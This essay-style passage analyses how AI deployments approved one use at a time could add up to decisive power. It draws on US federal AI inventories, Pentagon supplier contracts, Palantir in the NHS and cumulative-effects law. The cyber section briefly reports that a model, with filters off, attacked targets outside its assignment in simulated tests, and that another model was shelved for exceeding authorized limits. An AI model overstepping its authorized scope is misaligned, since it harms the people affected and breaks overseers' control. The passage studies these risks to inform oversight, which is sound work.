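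In *The Transformation of Europe* (1991), the legal scholar Joseph Weiler explained that governments had been relaxed about a generous reading of the Community's powers because each could veto any law it disliked. But the same 1987 treaty let a majority decide many questions about the single market, so a government could now be outvoted on subjects it had let the Community handle when it had a veto. Similarly, a country might approve an AI service because its use requires every ally's consent, and find ten years later that the allies have moved to majority voting.

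Courts have tried to enforce the limits. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a ban on nearly all tobacco advertising because parts of it went beyond the EU's power to improve the single market. The EU passed a narrower ban in 2003, which the Court upheld. Stephen Weatherill, a specialist in EU law, later argued that the Court's rulings had become a "drafting guide" for lawmakers. A reviewer who explains a refusal properly also shows the applicant how to succeed next time, which is good if the new version really is narrower, as it was here.

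Germany's Constitutional Court comes closest to a cumulative review. Since 1993 it has claimed the right to decide whether EU institutions have exceeded the powers Germany gave them. When it approved the Lisbon Treaty in 2009, it considered how much the German parliament could still decide, as well as what the new treaty transferred. It named areas where parliament had to keep room to decide, including criminal law, the use of force, and basic decisions on taxes and spending. It also required parliament to approve certain later extensions of EU power that wouldn't need a new treaty.

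This review is strong in principle, but the court has been reluctant to use it. In 2010 it said it would step in only if a breach was obvious and shifted power significantly. Under that rule, a series of small breaches could go unchecked unless the judges consider them together. In 2020 the court ruled for the first time that EU institutions had exceeded their powers, in a case about the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds. It threatened to stop Germany's central bank from taking part. The European Central Bank supplied documents justifying the purchases, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued.

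Members can also leave the European Union. The Lisbon Treaty set out a procedure, and the United Kingdom used it after 52% of its voters chose to leave in 2016. It left in January 2020, and nobody tried to keep it in by force. But Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility expects leaving to reduce the country's productivity by about 4% in the long run.

Unlike Britain, Greece didn't have its own currency and central bank. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected the terms of a rescue loan. The banks were already closed and depended on the European Central Bank for cash, and about a week later the government accepted terms that many people thought were harsher. Greece had the same legal right to leave as Britain, but it had no replacement currency ready.

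The EU's overall record is better than Turkey's. Its members can refuse new treaties, its courts sometimes enforce limits, and the United Kingdom has left. But the EU never acquired the power to prevent these things. Its budget is only about 1% of its members' income, it has no army, and it relies mostly on national officials to carry out its laws.

### Looking for steps that stopped

People who write about gaining political power in small steps tend to pick cases where the steps added up, such as postwar Hungary or Turkey. They rarely write books about attempts that stopped after the second step. If we looked only at the famous cases, we might conclude that the first step nearly always leads to the last.

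Britain's identity card scheme is an example of a project that was stopped. Parliament approved the cards and a national register of personal information in 2006. The government had issued about 15,000 cards when it lost the 2010 election, and the next government repealed the law and destroyed the register. Ending the scheme was easy because hardly anybody depended on the cards yet.

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency was developing Total Information Awareness, a set of tools for finding terrorists by searching through enormous amounts of data, potentially including travel and financial records. After a public outcry, Congress cut off the money in 2003, but it allowed some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence. Journalists later found that several had moved to other agencies under new names. Ending the programme therefore reduced what intelligence agencies could do by much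 less than the cancellation suggests.

*Democracy in Trouble* makes a more systematic comparison, pairing democracies that survived a leader's attempt to dismantle them with similar ones that didn't. The leaders attacked much the same targets in both groups, mainly the media, civil society and the courts. Where democracy survived, the leader had usually made serious mistakes, such as a major policy failure, and lost office. This suggests that some democracies survived more because their leaders were incompetent than because their safeguards worked.

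Many of the halted projects were also conspicuous. Total Information Awareness had a name that made its ambitions obvious, and the French Assembly knew in 1954 that it was voting on an army. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, parliament voted within about three hours to end it. These cases fit the idea that large moves provoke resistance and small ones don't. But they may be a biased sample, since a ministry that quietly turns down a minor extension doesn't make the news. The archives of regulators and parliamentary committees probably contain many such refusals that would be worth counting.

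### From governments to AI services

In all three bodies of evidence, power was easier to give than to take back. The people who approved the steps, or the rules for approving them, also changed. Turkey's courts got new judges, most of the members of Congress who voted in 2001 have left, and European governments lost many of their vetoes. Where someone did reverse a step, they usually had an independent way to act and something to fall back on. Ecuador's voters still had a fair referendum, and Britain still had its own currency.

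The main weakness of this comparison is that nobody in these cases had decisive power, so the figures on how often countries recover are poor evidence of what would happen if somebody did. Elected autocrats have lost elections, and armies have refused to fire on crowds, but elections and soldiers' refusals might not restrain a director with decisive power.

Turkey's changes also came more slowly, taking about fifteen years with several national elections along the way, whereas a company can upgrade a dozen services in a month. Legal powers also accumulate differently from technical ones, because a repeal can end a legal power but doesn't by itself remove a technical ability. Truman had the soldiers to hold the steel mills, but he returned the mills the day the Court ruled because he accepted that he had no right to them. To remove the ability that a shutdown service provides, engineers would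 have to delete the service or take away its access, and somebody might keep a copy.

AI services could be easier to supervise than presidents in one respect, because engineers can build a service to record every use in a log that the director can't alter. Reviewers can then compare the log with what they approved. Congress had no such record of how the 2001 authorization was used. In 2013, the Pentagon still refused to publish a full list of the groups it considered the country to be at war with.

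## Are AI deployments accumulating in this way now?

Governments and companies are deploying AI quickly, and they mostly approve it one use, one contract or one group of customers at a time. Some suppliers and directors would already be hard to replace, but none considered here has anything close to decisive power. The best records come from US civilian agencies, which must publish a list of their AI uses every year.

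### One use at a time

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, makes the rules for these uses. The current rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Officials approve *use cases*, which are specific situations where an agency uses AI to do part of its job. A use case needs special precautions only if it is *high-impact*, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, people's rights, their safety or critical infrastructure.

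For a high-impact use, the agency has to test the AI, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and an official then signs to accept the risk. Vought wants this official to be at "the lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to pick someone who is accountable for the results of the use case. Such a person will know the service well but will probably also want the use case to go ahead.

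Each agency has a chief AI officer, who can waive some of the required safeguards for a particular application. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", so the same person promotes AI and decides when to waive safeguards.

Agencies have to reassess a high-impact use after a significant modification, including a major change of purpose. But the required assessment covers one use case and doesn't require agencies to consider what the AI could do together with their other systems. Agencies must also share AI code and models with each other in most cases, and Vought encourages them to make their data compatible. Compatible systems save money and make it easier to change supplier, but they also make it easier to connect services that different officials approved separately.

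The number of federal AI uses is growing fast, but sources differ on how fast. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, 105% more than the 1,757 reported for 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a smaller increase, which fits the higher 2024 total of 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Some of the growth comes from more complete reporting. NASA's list went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it added research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the increase from the higher 2024 total is about 50%.

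About 12% of the uses, well over 400, count as high-impact. Another 110 fall into categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but agencies decided that they didn't meet the definition, often explaining that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that she finds this definition extremely narrow.

The definition can also miss the combined effect of several AI tools. Suppose an immigration officer uses one tool to translate documents, another to match faces, and three more to summarize the file, look for fraud and estimate risk. If the officer gives all five about the same weight, the agency might decide that none of them is a principal basis for the decision, even though the five together largely determine it.

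### Changing the label

Reviewers do sometimes stop an AI service. Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact AI uses or stop them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 deployed uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short.

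Hardly any agency used a waiver. One waiver covered a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the Energy Department doesn't class the tool as high-impact. But an agency can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a use isn't high-impact after all. The Energy Department did this for two uses, and the Environmental Protection Agency for a records system. These decisions may have been right, since one of the Energy Department's uses was an ordinary office assistant. Still, a low number of waivers is poor evidence that agencies are meeting the requirements.

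Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of purposes that agencies should presume to be high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI used to help evaluate applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

The published list can also go out of date quickly. The FBI disclosed 50 uses in January 2026, but its chief AI officer said in August that it had 139 approved uses. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) also reports that the FBI hadn't completed any of the risk requirements for the nine deployed high-impact uses on its January list. A spokesperson said the new approvals would appear in the next annual inventory.

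The IRS's review records also had gaps. An inspector general examined five high-impact AI uses that help the agency choose which cases to work on, and found no documented impact assessment for two. All five draw data from the same warehouse, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). A mistake in that data could therefore affect several of them at once, even if each passed its own review.

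The list also has larger gaps. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It also lets the other agencies report common uses collectively instead of describing each one. These include sorting email, booking travel, and cybersecurity, unless a particular use is high-impact. So an agency can report in a single line some of the uses that most resemble stabilization services.

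Most of the agencies on the list answer to the president, and some of their AI helps him direct them. Officials at the health department use AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with his executive orders on diversity programmes. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, has suggested that AI could check whether government policies are "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent". Elected presidents are entitled to have their lawful orders carried out, but AI could leave fewer officials in a position to object, as with the automated border patrol. Staff presumably still decide what to do about the grants the tools find.

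### The Pentagon's suppliers

The Pentagon doesn't have to publish a list of its AI deployments, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from contracts, announcements and lawsuits. Companies made some of the important decisions by changing what they allowed customers to do.

| When | Step | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses | OpenAI |
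| November 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon offered the AI model Claude to defence and intelligence agencies for classified work | The companies, then the agencies as customers |
| February 2025 | Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Google |
| June and July 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI won agreements worth up to $200 million each | The Pentagon's AI office |
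| December 2025 | The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives about three million staff access to AI, starting with Google's Gemini | Pentagon leaders |
| January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts | Hegseth |
| February to May 2026 | OpenAI, xAI, Google and others agreed to supply AI for classified networks | The Pentagon and the companies |

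Congress didn't vote separately on any of these steps, although it approves the Pentagon's budget and can investigate how the Pentagon spends it. The four agreements in 2025 could cost up to $800 million in total, less than 0.1% of that budget. That sum is a poor measure of what the models could eventually do with access to classified work, but it might seem too small to be worth much of a committee's time.

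In the summer of 2025, the US Army combined 75 contracts involving the data company Palantir into a single agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Army presented this as a way to get volume discounts and buy software faster. It evidently knew how much it was buying from Palantir, but its announcement included no assessment of how much it would depend on one supplier.

### A supplier that refused

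Anthropic tried to keep two limits on what the Pentagon could do with Claude. In the company's account, the department began using the model in March 2025 under a special policy for government customers, and in September it demanded permission for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to everything except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. (A court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) dates the first use to 2024.)

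The Pentagon argues that the law already limits what it may do and that a supplier shouldn't add limits of its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that the military should make operational decisions. But he argues that the most advanced AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

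On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, and struck down a designation made under one law. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record the government produced to justify its actions against Anthropic "slim".

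In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. The majority thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

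Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and in November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

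Whoever is right about the law, the dispute is evidence of who can restrain whom. The Pentagon worried that a supplier could change what its services would do, while the Pentagon's critics worried about a director that no supplier could refuse. Anthropic's refusal didn't deprive the Pentagon of advanced AI, because OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within a day of the first action against Anthropic. The government could also punish the refusal, which gives other suppliers a reason to be more cooperative.

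Some limits may have survived. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and it later added more explicit wording about surveillance. Critics doubted that these terms would do much to limit the Pentagon, since the agreement otherwise allowed all lawful purposes. Outsiders can't tell how much the terms restrain the Pentagon without seeing the whole contract and knowing how it uses the models.

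The dispute is also a rare test of how easily a government can stop using an AI service. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, but ETV Bharat suggests that the removal was still going on in late September, nearly seven months after the order. The Pentagon can evidently replace a supplier, but doing so takes months, even when the president orders it and several competitors want the work. Giving up advanced AI altogether would be much harder.

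### Palantir in the English health service

The National Health Service (NHS) in England began working with Palantir during the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, when officials urgently needed to know where beds, ventilators and staff were available. Palantir charged £1 for the first three months. NHS England, the body that ran the health service nationally, then bought more from the company.

| When | Price | What it bought |
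|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | £1 | Three months of work on a store of Covid data |
| December 2020 | About £23 million | Two more years |
| Winter 2022–23 | £11.5 million | A further six months |
| June 2023 | About £25 million | A move towards a permanent national platform |
| November 2023 | Up to £330 million | The Federated Data Platform, for up to seven years |

The first contracts didn't go through an open competition, but the last one did. A group led by Palantir, which had run a similar system for the same customer for more than three years, won it. That experience probably helped, but Palantir may also have made the best offer. The platform connects information about waiting lists, operating theatres, hospital beds and patients ready to go home.

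NHS England argues that the platform helps hospitals treat more patients and spares staff from working with dozens of separate systems. It also says Palantir may use the data only as the health service instructs. If so, NHS England and the hospitals direct the platform, while Palantir is a supplier with a lot of influence over the tools they use.

Campaigners did force some review of the series. The news site openDemocracy sued over the December 2020 contract, and in 2021 the government agreed not to extend Palantir's work beyond Covid without consulting the public. The later contract therefore got far more scrutiny than the first. By then, however, officials were comparing a new platform with a system many of them already relied on, rather than with having none.

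Who directs the platform is also changing. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the health department. That would give ministers more direct control of the national part of a platform that NHS England had bought as a separate body. This resembles the reshuffle in the opening example, except that the government announced it openly and needs Parliament to pass a law. The hospitals also remain responsible for their own patients' data.

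Leaving the platform is legally possible, but it becomes harder as more hospitals join, retrain their staff and switch off older software. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of dependence. It could give Palantir a strong position in price negotiations and ministers a detailed view of what hospitals are doing. Neither would enable anyone to overpower a country.

### AI that finds weaknesses in software

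The closest match to the services Drexler imagined is the use of advanced AI for cyber-defence. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Instead, Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

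Anthropic's justification was that defenders needed a head start, because other developers would soon have models with similar abilities. This is very close to Drexler's argument for preparing defences before the threat arrives. It is also reasonable, since fixing a flaw today prevents an attack through that flaw next year.

Anthropic made the decision itself. It discussed the model with American officials, but no law required any public body to approve the release or the list of partners. Later in April, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials objected to Anthropic's proposal to give about 70 more organizations access. The objection was an informal review, without published criteria or a clear legal basis. The same government was trying to remove Anthropic's products from the Pentagon at the time.

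OpenAI widened access in stages. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosens restrictions for security professionals who verify their identity. In April it said it would extend the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest risk level in its safety framework.

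Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organizations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI next plans to expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

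OpenAI defined the Critical level, judged that Astra had reached it, and chose who could use the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, tested an early version but had no power to block the release. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. The institute published this result on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began.

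Companies sometimes decide against a deployment themselves. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision is encouraging, but it covers only that release, and OpenAI could reverse it without anyone else's approval.

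In one respect, these programmes are less threatening than a system of surveillance and shutdown. If Microsoft uses an AI model to find a flaw and then fixes it, the fix remains even if the developer later withdraws the model, and it protects Microsoft's customers against the developer too. But a flaw is dangerous until people install the fix, and whoever has the best model may know about many such flaws at once. How much Anthropic and OpenAI can see of what their customers find depends on agreements that are mostly private.

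### The cases compared

| Case | Who approves? | What do they approve? | Who is the director? | Do the services reinforce each other? | How easy is it to reverse? | Does anyone report the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American civilian agencies | Officials in each agency | One use case | Agency heads, with the president above most of them | Sometimes, through shared data and models | Fairly easy for a single use | Yes, as a yearly count, but not as combined powers |
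| Pentagon | Pentagon officials and the Defense Secretary | Contracts, networks and terms of use | The Defense Secretary and the president | Probably, but the details are secret | One supplier takes months to replace | Not in public |
| Palantir in the NHS | NHS England | Contracts and extensions | NHS England and hospitals, with ministers taking over the national role | Yes, because linked records are more useful | Legally possible, but harder every year | Spending and use, but not dependence |
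| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Access for chosen organizations | Anthropic controls access, and users choose the tasks | A little, if findings reach one place | Anthropic can withdraw access, but fixes remain | Only what Anthropic publishes |
| GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak | OpenAI | Access and safeguards for groups of users | OpenAI controls access, and users choose the tasks | A little, if findings reach one place | OpenAI can withdraw access, but fixes remain | Only what OpenAI publishes |

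The clearest sign of accumulation is dependence. The Pentagon needed months to remove one model, and the NHS has gone from a £1 emergency contract to a platform that could last until 2030. Government bodies also commonly share suppliers. Palantir works for the US Army, the NHS and Britain's Ministry of Defence, while OpenAI and Google serve both civilian agencies and the Pentagon.

But most of these customers have alternatives. The Pentagon deals with several competing AI developers. The FBI's chief AI officer says the bureau builds its services so that it can "plug and play" different models, which should make it easier to drop a supplier.

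There is less evidence that the services multiply each other's effects. This is most likely to happen at the Pentagon, because the same models could help analyse intelligence, plan an operation and write software for the weapons involved. In the earlier example of four services, most of the danger came from the last approval, but an outsider can't tell whether the Pentagon has approved one of the four or three.

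There is also little sign in these cases that rivals or allies are closing down their own defences because they trust someone else's. The dispute with Anthropic may even have had the opposite effect by reminding foreign governments that an American supplier might have to choose between its customers and Washington.

### Dependence isn't decisive power

These directors are far from decisive power, because everyone else could stop them if they tried. If OpenAI used Astra against the American government, officials could seize its data centres and arrest its executives. Anthropic's experience suggests that even a very valuable AI company has little protection against a hostile government except the courts and its other customers. NHS England's directors would be even weaker, because Parliament could dismiss them.

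The Pentagon is a harder case because it runs the most powerful military in the world. But most of that power comes from ships, aircraft and nuclear weapons that it had before AI chatbots existed. AI may be increasing America's advantage, though the published agreements don't show by how much. Even if the increase were large, China and Russia could still use their own nuclear weapons to do unacceptable damage in return.

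These services also lack important parts of the combined system in the opening example. None of the companies or agencies described here has announced a service that can find AI projects worldwide and switch off their data centres. A military cyber unit may secretly have some of that ability. Models like Mythos Preview and Astra could become part of such a service, because a flaw that a defender would repair may also let an attacker disable the computer.

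Counting contracts and users would also give no warning of a director that gained decisive power by secretly deploying AI internally, without making anyone depend on its services.

### What nobody has counted

Some of these questions could be answered fairly easily with better public records. The federal inventory already has a field where agencies name the supplier behind each use, so a researcher could count how many high-impact uses rely on the same company. Finding out which uses share data would be harder, because the inventory has no general field for links between uses.

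The most serious gap is in defence and intelligence, where the services could add most to a director's power and the public knows least. Congressional committees may have secret totals. If they do, someone could be privately reviewing the deployments together, but the public can't check whether that review covers combined powers or only spending.

There is also very little information about refusals. The inventory includes retired uses, which were about 9% of the 2025 total, but it doesn't record proposals that officials rejected before development began. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish complete lists of the organizations they turned away. Without this information, nobody can tell whether reviewers stop the most worrying services early or approve nearly everything.

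Finally, hardly anyone has tested what would happen without the services. A hospital could list the tasks it can still do when the data platform is down, and an agency could time how long its staff need to change models. The removal of Claude from the Pentagon must have produced a lot of evidence of this kind, but the Pentagon hasn't published which tasks slowed or stopped.

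## What rules make someone judge the total?

A rule that makes somebody judge the combined system will slow approval of its parts, so it matters how well step-by-step approval works without such a rule. Some well-known arguments in political science and philosophy favour small steps.

### The case for going step by step

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can't list every goal, option and consequence before they act. Instead they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, which he thought was wise. A small change resembles earlier changes, so officials have some idea of what it will do. They can check that prediction before they go further, and correct a mistake fairly quickly. People can also agree on a measure for different reasons, as a privacy campaigner and a general might if both wanted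 hospitals to have better network security.

Karl Popper had made a related argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A government that reforms one institution at a time can learn from the results, but one that rebuilds a whole society at once can't tell which change caused which problem. Rebuilding everything also takes so much central power that the government will probably stop listening to complaints. Popper wanted political thinkers to worry less about who should rule and more about how to stop bad rulers from doing too much damage, so small steps that ended with a director nobody could remove would defeat his purpose.

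An example with invented numbers shows when small steps can help. Suppose a programme has an 80% chance of producing 10 units of benefit and a 20% chance of causing 30 units of harm. Launching it all at once has an average value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the government can try a tenth of it first, it can stop a harmful programme after 3 units of harm, or complete a good one and get the full 10 units of benefit. The average value then rises to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4.

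The government loses that advantage if it can't reverse the trial, for example because the old staff have left and the programme now has to continue. The advantage also disappears if the reviewer can no longer say no, or if the evidence arrives too late. When problems take two years to appear and a supplier upgrades a service every month, 24 upgrades go through before anyone knows how the first one turned out.

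The evidence condition is especially hard to meet when services are complementary. In the earlier example, the good record of the first three services would be poor evidence about what happens after the fourth is approved.

In 1964, Yehezkel Dror objected that Lindblom's "muddling through" suits a government only if its present policies work reasonably well and its problems and tools change slowly. AI tools are changing very quickly, so experience with last year's network monitoring may be a bad guide to next year's.

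### Adding up environmental effects

Environmental lawyers have long worked with rules that require judging totals. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 makes US federal agencies assess a project's environmental effects before they approve it. An agency may not *segment* a project, which means dividing it into pieces so that each looks harmless. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency must consider proposals together if they are pending at the same time and would have "cumulative or synergistic" effects on a region.

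From 1978, White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) rules also required agencies to assess *cumulative effects*. Agencies had to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, "regardless of what agency (Federal or non-Federal) or person" was responsible. CEQ required this kind of review until 2020, and again from 2022 through 2024, according to *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025).

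The dispute over Keystone XL, a pipeline that would have carried oil from Canada's tar sands into the United States, shows what the rule could do. In 2018 a federal judge found that the State Department had broken the law, partly by failing to consider the pipeline's greenhouse gas emissions together with those of a second pipeline, Alberta Clipper. The department had to produce another environmental statement (Paterson 2026, *After Cumulative Effects*). It didn't have to reject the pipeline, because NEPA allows an agency to approve a project even after describing serious harm the project would cause.

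The Supreme Court narrowed this review in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to take crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. An appeals court said the board should have studied the extra drilling at one end and the refining at the other, because the railway's undisputed purpose was to increase oil production. All eight justices who took part disagreed. According to Kranz and Perls, the ruling lets an agency leave out projects that are separate in time or place, or that other people would start and the agency has no authority over. Under the ruling, judges should also defer to the agency on which projects to include.

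The Court offered the reassurance that other agencies would review the drilling and refining. Kranz and Perls object that it gave no evidence for this. Even if those agencies did, separate reviews don't assess the total effect. By the same reasoning, the trade ministry in the opening example could ignore the shutdown service because the allied governments would review it. Paterson calls this jurisdictional segmentation, where the boundaries between agencies split the project without the applicant having to.

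The ruling left some room for argument. It didn't specifically address cumulative effects, according to *One Year After Seven County* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's review of dozens of later decisions. An article on JD Supra points out that the Court accepted that some projects belong together, such as a ski resort and houses built next to it at the same time.

In practice, though, WilmerHale found that agencies won more than 80% of the cases. Agencies often won before the ruling too, so the reasons judges give are better evidence of a change than the win rate. In one later case, an appeals court let the regulator of a gas pipeline leave the power plant turbine that the pipeline would supply out of its review, because the regulator had no authority over turbines. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* lists four appeals that year in which challengers complained of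 segmentation and lost. Challengers had won two cases on cumulative effects earlier in 2025. In one of these, the Forest Service had failed to discuss how the effects of a forest project would combine with those of a second, foreseeable project.

Federal agencies are also removing the written rules. CEQ finished withdrawing its regulations in January 2026. The Interior Department dropped its own requirement for cumulative analysis the next month, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*.

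Some of the pressure to narrow these reviews came from people with legitimate complaints, including developers of environmentally useful projects. The main Keystone XL statement of 2014 ran to 3,600 pages. Few decision-makers will read that much, so a similar review for AI services should produce a short judgment of the total.

### Ireland's bogs

European law has a more direct rule against splitting. A 1985 directive required governments to assess projects likely to have significant environmental effects, but let them set thresholds for some types of project. Ireland chose 70 hectares for new forests, 50 for peat extraction and 100 for land reclamation, and smaller projects needed no assessment.

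In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, holding that a country that sets a size limit must also make sure people can't get round it by splitting projects. Ireland already added together adjacent forests planted by or for the same applicant within three years. But several developers could each plant just under the 70-hectare limit next to one another, and nobody would have to assess the result. An AI rule that added up only the services of one agency or one supplier would leave the same gap.

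In the Burren, an area of rare limestone pavement, a survey found 59 newly reclaimed sites covering 256 hectares. The average site was just over four hectares, far below the threshold, and none had been assessed. Ireland replied that this was a tiny part of the Burren's 30,000 hectares, and that the Commission hadn't proved that anyone was abusing the thresholds. The judges ruled against Ireland without requiring such proof, because the wording of the Irish rules let projects with a significant combined effect escape review.

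That principle is useful for AI, because a reviewer who has to wait for proof of abuse may be too late to act. The Court itself ruled late, ten years after the Commission sent its first formal letter to Ireland in 1989. By then, bulldozers had already levelled some of the pavement. Ireland lost a second case about its thresholds in 2008, over other types of project.

### Companies that buy rivals one at a time

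Competition authorities face a similar problem when a company buys many small rivals. In the United States, companies usually have to report a merger in advance only if its value exceeds a threshold, which was $126.4 million in 2025. The economist Thomas Wollmann found that after Congress raised the threshold from $10 million to $50 million in 2001, mergers between competitors became more common among the deals that companies no longer had to report.

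In their 2023 merger guidelines, the two federal competition authorities say they may examine a whole series of acquisitions if a merger is part of one. The Trump administration kept these guidelines when it took office in 2025. They explain how officials intend to apply the law, and courts don't have to follow them.

The main test so far is the Federal Trade Commission's case against U.S. Anesthesia Partners. The private equity firm Welsh Carson helped set up the company in 2012, and the company then bought more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas. The Commission sued both in 2023, claiming that the series of purchases had let the company raise prices. It accused Welsh Carson of designing the strategy. In May 2024 a judge allowed the case against the company to continue but dismissed the one against Welsh Carson, which by then had only a minority stake. Welsh Carson later accepted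 limits on its involvement in a settlement. The case shows that the Commission can challenge a series of purchases, but it sued more than a decade after the company was set up, and the court dismissed its claims against the alleged designer of the strategy.

The EU's merger regulation has a simpler rule. If the same parties make two or more deals within two years, officials treat them as a single deal made on the date of the last one. Nobody has to prove that the parties planned the deals together. But the rule doesn't cover a company that buys ten businesses from ten different owners.

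### Tax steps

American tax courts can treat several formally separate steps as one under the step-transaction doctrine. In *Pierre v. Commissioner* (2010), a woman had put about $4.25 million into a company. She transferred half of the company to each of two family trusts by giving each trust 9.5% and selling it another 40.5% on the same day. Splitting the transfers reduced their taxable value, because a small stake gives its owner less control and is worth less per share than a large one. The Tax Court treated each trust's gift and sale as a single transfer of 50%, although this changed the valuation only slightly.

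The doctrine works well against someone with a plan. Courts may combine steps if the taxpayer had a binding commitment to the later ones, intended the final result from the start, or took early steps that would have been pointless without the rest. In *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), a telephone company had transferred a new company to its shareholders in two stages, in 1961 and 1963. The Supreme Court refused to combine the stages because the telephone company hadn't committed itself to the second when it carried out the first.

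The security agency in the opening example would probably escape all three tests. In 2028 it had not committed to a shutdown service, may not have thought of one, and had a good use for network monitoring alone. A cumulative review of AI services therefore can't depend on proving intent.

### A budget for small losses

Computer scientists have a more exact way to limit a total. When a statistics office publishes figures about a group, each release may reveal a little about the people in it. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits this by adding random noise. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let *S* be any set of possible outputs. A method *M* has a privacy loss of at most *ε* if, for every such pair and every *S*,

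Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

Seeing the output can therefore multiply the odds that a particular person is in the data by at most *e*^*ε*. If *ε* is 0.5, this limit is about 1.6. A second release can multiply the odds by 1.6 again, so the values of *ε* add up. Twenty releases at 0.5 each total 10, which raises the limit to about 22,000.

Suppose an outsider starts out thinking there is one chance in 1,000 that a woman's record is in a database.

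| Releases | Total *ε* | The odds can rise by a factor of | The outsider's estimate can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.2% |
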